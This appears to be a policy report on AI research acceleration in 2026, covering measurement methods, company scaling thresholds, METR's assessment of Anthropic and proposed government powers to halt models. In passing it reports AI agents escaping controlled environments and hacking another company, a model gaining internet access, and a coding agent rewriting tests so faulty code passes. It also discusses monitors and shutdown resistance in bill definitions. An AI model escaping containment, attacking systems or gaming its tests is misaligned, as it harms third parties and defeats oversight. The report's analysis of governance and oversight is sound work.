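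The index also has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that a one-point gain need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale, unlike one degree on a thermometer. An index can still serve as a limit, since a limit only requires that a higher score means a more capable model. But a regulator that wants a year's warning has to know how many points the best score will rise in a year. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. A limit set to give 12 months' warning at the old rate would have given little more than six.

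Outsiders can usually test only what developers release. In August 2026, Anthropic already had an unreleased model with about the same pretraining loss as Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released by early December. Developers can use unreleased models for research, so evaluators' access to them matters at least as much as the quality of the tests.

### AI's share in AI research

If the main fear is recursive self-improvement, it makes sense to measure how much AI research AI systems are doing. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that recommendations released by California's governor in November 2026 would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. A cap would require some way to measure it. El Colombiano's *Anthropic revela cómo mide el riesgo de que su IA se desarrolle* reported that in September Anthropic had published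 three measures that it thought would give a better understanding of the pace of development.

The share of research work that AI does is a misleading measure of acceleration, though an obvious one to choose. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Its speed doubles when AI does half the work, and is ten times the original at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. In uranium enrichment, by contrast, most of the work comes early. A regulator that set its trigger at 90% might think it had waited until the last moment, even though most of the acceleration was still to come.

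Real research would speed up less than this, because experiments take computer time however quickly AI designs them. Surveys of researchers can also overstate the speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, whereas METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The staff may have been exaggerating, or they may have been right about their own tasks while something else slowed the research.

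Experiments could do better than surveys, but they have problems too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took. In a pilot published in November, METR randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. This isolates the benefit of a better model, but only for one small task, and a regulator would want to know the benefit across the whole research programme.

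*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company record all its computing work and classify it by whether it improves AI capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, work on capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one, and much of the rest goes to serving customers. This method doesn't require measuring productivity, and it covers the experiments that a limit on single training runs misses.

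The auditor would need to catch companies that disguise capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of, for example, 30 projects from the supposedly harmless category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute goes to capabilities work, the sample has a 96% chance of including some of it. If only 2% does, the chance falls to 45%. In both cases the auditor still has to recognise the work from a description. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even against a company trying hard to cheat. That would be enough to detect a cut from 66% to 20%.

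A limit on shares has another loophole. If a company cuts capabilities work from about 66% to 20% of its compute and then builds 3.3 times as much computing capacity, it will be using as much compute for that work as before. The limit would also have to apply to the total compute used for capabilities work.

Much also depends on what counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that companies cannot escape by relabelling what they do. Counting everything an AI company does would achieve this, but it would leave no room for safety research or for offering AI to the public, which spreads access more widely. They therefore propose exceptions, and would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat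 work that uses little compute as negligible, which may be their riskiest assumption. Pachocki points out that researchers in this field have missed simple insights for years, and an AI system might find one without running many experiments. Dean and Larsen's records would include the compute the system used to think, but this might be too little to stand out.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviewees were split over whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, and some gave reasons why particular remedies might be worse than the problem. Almost all of them favoured more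 transparency.

Their other answers suggest why red lines would be difficult. Most expected AI to progress gradually from assisting programmers to handling parts of a project and then to running whole research cycles, which leaves no obvious place for a line. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use, where outsiders would not see a line being crossed. Competition is another obstacle. One professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

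The study is a better record of the arguments than of how many researchers hold each view, because 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews also took place before the advances of 2026, which may have changed some minds. Still, the preference for transparency fits what can be measured today. Outsiders can already ask for compute records, but nobody yet has the measure that a red line on automated research requires.

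### Using several measures together

Outsiders using Kaplan's package would have to decide how many of its measures must raise an alarm before they act. Suppose each of four measures misses 30% of dangerous projects and raises an alarm over 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If outsiders act on a single alarm, they miss fewer than 1% of dangerous projects but act against 34% of harmless ones. If they wait for all four, they almost never act against a harmless project, but they miss 76% of dangerous ones. Requiring at least two alarms works much better, because outsiders then miss 8% of dangerous projects and act against 5% of harmless ones.

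Real measures would do worse because some failures affect all of them at once. If a developer completely conceals a model, every measure fails, as would happen if Iran enriched uranium at a plant that inspectors did not know about. However, the measures fail for partly different reasons, as the table shows.

| Measure | What it captures | Who can see it | When it gives warning | Main ways it fails |
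|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train one model | The developer; outsiders can only estimate it | Before training starts | Better algorithms need less of it; it leaves out the research behind the model |
| Pretraining loss | How badly the base model predicts new text | The developer; outsiders need shared test data to compare companies | During pretraining, before most reinforcement learning | It misses gains from reinforcement learning; developers can cheaply make it look worse |
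| Capability tests and indices | What the finished model can do | Anyone with access to the model, which for internal models means the developer and its invited evaluators | After training, often after internal use has begun | Models outgrow the tests or recognise them; index points have no fixed meaning |
| AI's share in AI research | How far AI is speeding up its own development | The developer, and auditors with access to its records | Before the next model exists, but without showing how near the danger is | Definitions are disputed; shares and self-reports are poor guides to speed |

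## Company thresholds and what happened when they were reached

Frontier developers can see their own training runs, test results and research records, so they can detect that a threshold has been reached sooner than any outsider. They also have the most to lose by responding. Still, the leading companies have set thresholds for themselves since 2023, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. By then it had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short.

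### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a tripwire that an expanding actor sets for itself. The developer names a capability, such as giving a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, and chooses a test that would reveal it. It lists the safeguards that a model with this capability would need, such as filters on dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model's weights. It also says who judges the results and can hold the model back, usually the company's own leaders, who also have to consider revenue and competitors.

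Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, drawing on ideas from the evaluation group now called METR. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised to publish such thresholds and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below them.

The commitments have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it released its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies already had the safeguards ready, so neither case shows what a company would do if its commitments required a long delay.

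In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Self-improvement reaches Critical if, for example, AI delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and does so for several months. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, with advice from an internal group. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it had added safety cases, which use evidence to argue that a model is safe enough. It said it had also added a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

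Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, with tests meant to warn the company before a model reaches one. Its September 2025 version includes a level for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster. Anthropic's equivalent threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so a company whose pace had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but remain far below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

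### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not provide the safeguards a model required. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new version a plan of action and found nothing in it likely to bind the company in any important way. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and keeps a list of safety goals, which it can change. Its top executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, can block a big advance in capability.

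The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. thezvi objects that if those recommendations describe what safety requires, a company doing less is not safe by its own account. Anthropic could accept this and still think that stopping alone would make matters worse. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would do little except change who leads.

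### A threshold for the speed of research

Under Anthropic's policy, as described in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic says its models are not close to that. The second is if Anthropic observes or expects "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", meaning two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year.

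Anthropic decides what counts as ordinary by comparing the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

For much of 2026 Anthropic judged its models one at a time. In June it placed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5 on the expected trendline, and it later said Fable 5.1's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends". Judging models this way can miss a gradual acceleration. This is the salami problem again, except that here the company may be misleading itself. If each model makes progress 10% faster than the one before, none of them departs from the recent trend, but after eight models the pace has more than doubled.

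In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up a lot before AI could do all of it. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and said it was less sure of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements (Benzinga, 2026).

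METR calculated from a private version of the August report, which contained more data, that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The public version accurately gave the factor only as less than 2, but METR said the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

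### METR's assessment

METR staff then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work from 12 August to 29 October, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. These details come from extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

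METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7. METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

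METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the 1.9 figure is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The policy requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. If it required AI to cause the whole doubling, 1.7 would fall short.

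The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the acceleration may look larger than it is. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated what models can do in practice, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident it had found them all.

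Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that material had been removed and to say whether its findings depended on it. It said that they did. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up could help others go faster too (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). This is a serious reason, but a company could use it to justify hiding almost anything about its research.

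### Whether Anthropic had crossed the line

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law requires a company doing so to describe its risks. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the study or seen the unredacted version. Cotra argued that both parts of the definition held because progress had been about twice as fast for a year and AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast.

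Cotra also tried to explain how staff could report being 12 times as productive when the models were improving only twice as fast. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, tripling the rate of improvement in algorithms requires nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra put this multiple at four to nine, rising to perhaps ten because new ideas become harder to find.

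This shows that individuals could gain twelvefold while the company gains twofold. It does little to confirm either number, because METR considered the informal polls behind the twelvefold figure very weak evidence, and the result is sensitive to the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

Much of the disagreement about the threshold came from its wording. Suppose a company's score is now rising by 19 points a year, after averaging 10 a year in the earlier period. The ratio is 1.9. But if the baseline is the fastest sustained stretch of that period, when the score rose by 12 points a year, the ratio is only 1.6. If AI was already providing one of the 10 points, the baseline without AI is 9 and the ratio is 2.1. Reasonable people could agree on every test score but choose different baselines, and so disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

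An average over the preceding year also lags behind the current pace. Suppose the pace rises steadily to three times its old level over two years. It doubles after 12 months, but the average over the preceding year does not reach double the old level until month 18, when the current pace is already 2.5 times the old one. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in its filings, warning investors in October that it might not recognise an acceleration until afterwards and adding a week later that this had already happened.

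The policy deals with the delay by letting Anthropic act on what it expects. On 9 November the company said that Mythos 5.2, its newest release, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on current models. The statements are consistent because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the whole programme. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

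Acting on a forecast is sensible when observation would come too late. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted its forecasts from METR's report. The setting may also have mattered. A company can be sued for understating a risk to investors, but it loses little by declaring a threshold met a few months early if nothing drastic follows.

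### What crossing the threshold required

Anthropic's policy calls for a state the company describes as "eyes on everything", in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports open to outside review. When it declared the threshold met, it said it was still evaluating the implications, and nothing drastic followed from the policy itself.

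Another item on the list was for Anthropic to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders who earn rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company achieved this goal for its biological weapons filters on 6 October, a month before it declared the threshold met.

These measures could make a fast research programme safer and might catch a model sabotaging its successor, but they do not slow the programme down. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Crossing Anthropic's threshold therefore triggered more scrutiny, as crossing a compute threshold does under California's law.

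### Pauses and pacing

Companies slowed some work in 2026, though no capability threshold forced them to. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model reaching the internet is a definite event, like a first nuclear test, and that probably made the September decision easier than one based on a gradual trend would have been.

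On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed a broader slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to extracts in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment.

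His plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then negotiate with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman agreeing that frontier development needed pacing. Anthropic committed only to the first step, giving evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this commits the company to being watched but leaves any slowdown dependent on others.

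Amodei (2026) went somewhat further on 30 November in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he outlined principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It had also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work such as alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

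According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. This gives evaluators time to test the model but hardly slows research, because staff can keep using the previous one. If the new model would make them 10% faster, they lose 1.4 days of work by waiting.

The six-week delay is more substantial, but its effect is hard to estimate. Researchers who remain on capabilities work can keep improving their methods, so the January run may produce a better model than the November run would have. Moving 100 people slows this progress, but how much depends on how much of the research AI now does. If AI is now the main source of acceleration, reassigning people may matter less than limiting the computing power that AI systems can use for research.

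Outsiders cannot verify any of these pauses from public information. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known that a run was due in November, and a company could describe a delay caused by late chips as a safety measure. OpenAI could have continued some of its work under another name. There is no particular evidence that either company misled anyone, but governments, and rivals deciding whether to slow down in response, would want stronger evidence than a blog post.

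### Whether companies move their thresholds

Critics say that companies keep to their thresholds until the thresholds become inconvenient. The blogger thezvi wrote that people had relied on Anthropic's earlier promises when making important decisions, and that version 3.0 broke those promises. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicted that if a model crossed a line in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the line or find another way to ignore the event. He also expected that a developer would act if a model was plainly dangerous but technically under the line. On this view, the written threshold adds little to the company's judgement.

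Earlier, in May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If each company can relax its requirements when another does, the least careful developer may end up setting the standard for all of them.

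The defence of these revisions is that nobody in 2023 knew enough to write good thresholds. Developers had to guess which capabilities would matter and how to test for them, and many of those tests have since become too easy. A company that could never revise its first attempt would either publish something very vague or end up following rules that no longer made sense. Some of Anthropic's revisions have also been stricter. Under version 3.0, its security has to cover insider threats again. Anthropic also did not raise its acceleration threshold as its models approached it. The threshold was already a doubling of the pace of progress in October 2024, when Anthropic put the usual growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) at about 35-fold a year and set the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold.

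According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei's list of choices that sacrificed revenue or part of Anthropic's lead includes delaying the release of Mythos, supporting California's SB 53 and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. thezvi accepts that these were sacrifices but thinks that circumstances forced some of them. The choices are decent evidence that the company will give up money for safety, and weaker evidence that it would give up its lead, which a long pause might require.

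Early thresholds were provisional, which is a good reason to revise the tests but a much weaker reason to drop the requirement that a developer stop when it finds its safeguards inadequate. Anthropic justifies dropping the requirement by pointing to competition, but earlier versions of its policy already accounted for competition by making an exception if a rival was sufficiently reckless.

The competitive argument still has some force. In November, Anthropic's best internal model was about ten points ahead of OpenAI's best public one on Anthropic's index, and Anthropic had gained about ten points since August. If Anthropic alone had stopped, it could have held back the frontier for about three months, or less if OpenAI had a better unreleased model. Three months of extra safety work might be valuable at a critical moment, but an open-ended pause would mostly have let someone else take the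 lead. This is a better argument for promising a limited pause than for promising none.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This commitment is weaker than the one the company dropped, because it includes no test and leaves the decision to Anthropic itself.

### What embedded evaluators can and cannot add

Evaluators working inside a company can check things that a reader of its reports cannot. They could confirm that the November run did not start, that staff changed jobs and that nobody used a new model for capabilities work before the 14 days had passed. Amodei wants them to report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Under his plan they can publish without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

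METR's work that autumn was separate from this arrangement, but it suggests how useful such access is. In its review of the August risk report, METR disclosed that, by its calculation, a figure published as less than 2 was 1.97. At the end of an 11-week study of models that the public had never seen, METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret what they had read. More access would have helped the public, but it would not have settled which baseline to use. Anthropic could settle that by publishing a formula before the next set of results.

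Evaluators depend on the companies they examine. METR takes no payment for its work, but developers provide the models and computing credits it uses. According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators may therefore miss projects they aren't told about, which is also the main worry about Iran's enrichment programme.

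They also cannot stop a training run. If they reported that a company had broken its word, any response would have to come from employees, customers, investors or a government.

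## Government powers to halt a developer

An evaluator who finds that a company has broken its word can only report it, whereas a government can order the company to stop. The American government came close to doing so on 12 June 2026, when it barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two strongest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The government relied on export law because Congress had passed no law for halting AI models. Members of Congress, California's governor and Anthropic have since proposed powers to halt models. They disagree mainly about whether the trigger should be serious harm, an imminent danger of it, or a certain level of capability.

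### The export controls of June 2026

The models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying system, but Fable, which Anthropic had released to the public that week, had extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreigner use either model anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it cut off all of them. An American official confirmed the order. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier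 model.

The law firm Mayer Brown examined the legal basis in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. He stretched both. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought it lacked that power.

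Lutnick gave no reason for the order. According to press reports, another American company had told officials that researchers could get round Fable's safeguards and use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and the response disproportionate. It argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

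On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. The same day, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Officials could therefore get a similar result without an order. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The controls had lasted 18 days. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the department had never explained them.

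The episode shows that a government can take a leading model out of use within hours, before anyone has reported harm. Outsiders cannot judge whether it should have done so. The order may have prevented attacks or given Anthropic time to repair its safeguards, or it may have been a false alarm. It restricted the use of existing models but left Anthropic free to train new ones, though for two weeks the company's foreign researchers needed a licence to work with its best systems.

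In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

### Acting after harm or a loss of control

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one such process after OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled environment and hacked another company, as Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the secretary of homeland security act after a "covered incident", such as unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.

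The other kinds require no harm. They include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last is very broad. A coding agent that rewrites a test so its faulty program passes has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and nobody would want the government to shut down a model for that. The main safeguard is that the secretary's response must be proportionate, which could mean suspending a few accounts or shutting down the whole system.

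Lieu and Moran excluded incidents that happen during structured testing. A company might try to use this exclusion when a model escapes from a test, but a model that is attacking another company is surely outside the test.

The weakest part of the bill is its reporting deadline, which would give companies up to 15 days to tell officials about an incident. Suppose an escaped system has done $1 million of damage when its developer notices, and the total doubles every day. The damage would pass $100 million within a week and reach about $33 billion by the deadline. With a 48-hour deadline, officials would hear of the incident by the time the damage reached $4 million, and the clauses on lost control would let them act at once.

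The bill would also let the secretary act only against large companies. It covers systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10^25 operations, slightly below California's threshold of 10^26. The same money will buy more operations as chips get cheaper, but the secretary would have to update the definitions every year. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation.

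### Acting on an imminent catastrophe

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the leading federal bill. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model evading control.

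This bar may be lower than it looks, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, the definition requires only the risk to be present, so the disaster itself could be years away. That would be far looser than the *Caroline* test for a first strike in war. But a court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", so it is unclear how early the secretary could act.

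The secretary could start with a provisional order, which would take effect when the developer received it. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the department would then have 30 days to decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. Courts could review the evidence only after a final order, although they could hear constitutional claims earlier. An 18-day halt like the one in June could therefore begin and end without any judge considering whether the danger was real.

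The emergency power applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, although it will more likely need to be lowered. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 already fall below it, and better algorithms will bring more models under it.

*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the reporting requirement would be triggered more easily than the power to act. Developers would have to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, whether or not it had hurt anyone, but the secretary could issue an emergency order only if the risk was catastrophic.

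Anthropic began circulating its own draft, the AEGIS Act, which Politico revealed on 16 October. Its numbers are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt anything, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

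Anthropic has an interest in a high bar for halting a developer, having just lost two products for 18 days. It also reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, and disagreements with the company put a Senate bill by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on hold (Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*). But Anthropic also has a fair reason to want a judge involved, because the order it received on a Friday afternoon came without an explanation.

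Both proposals try to prevent officials from bypassing their procedures. The AEGIS draft would forbid any other department or official to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act would forbid officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through its own procedure. The FRONTIER rule might not have stopped Lutnick, who cited foreign military intelligence rather than catastrophic risk. A government could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason.

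### Acting on capability

The EU's AI Act already imposes duties before any accident has happened. Developers must assess and reduce risks once a model's training takes more than 10^25 operations, a threshold used as a proxy for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold, and its scientific advisers can alert it to a model that worries them.

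The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce the risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers have no emergency timetable, so they suit a regulator that has months to act. They concern models on the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches that market.

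California's existing law, SB 53, does not let the state halt a model. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. In September 2026, after several escapes by AI agents, he asked state agencies how to require one (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

The agencies' report, dated 16 November, recommends two powers. The first is the power to issue an emergency order against a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous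 AI models*. California could act earlier than under the AEGIS draft, because a serious risk of losing control would be enough.

The second power, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes it as a limit on the computing power a company may give to AI systems doing AI research (*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). Companies would have to disclose how much they use for this purpose. A cap would be an indirect capability trigger, since it would measure the computing power used for automated research rather than the capabilities that research produces.

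Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that the auditors who supply evidence are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. The state might therefore have officials assign auditors to companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

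None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported.

### The powers compared

Only the first two powers in the table exist today.

| Power | What sets it off | Who decides, and on what proof | How fast | Range of responses | Appeal |
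|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A national security risk from foreign access | Commerce Department; it published no evidence in June | Within hours in June | Licences and exemptions | Licence application; courts |
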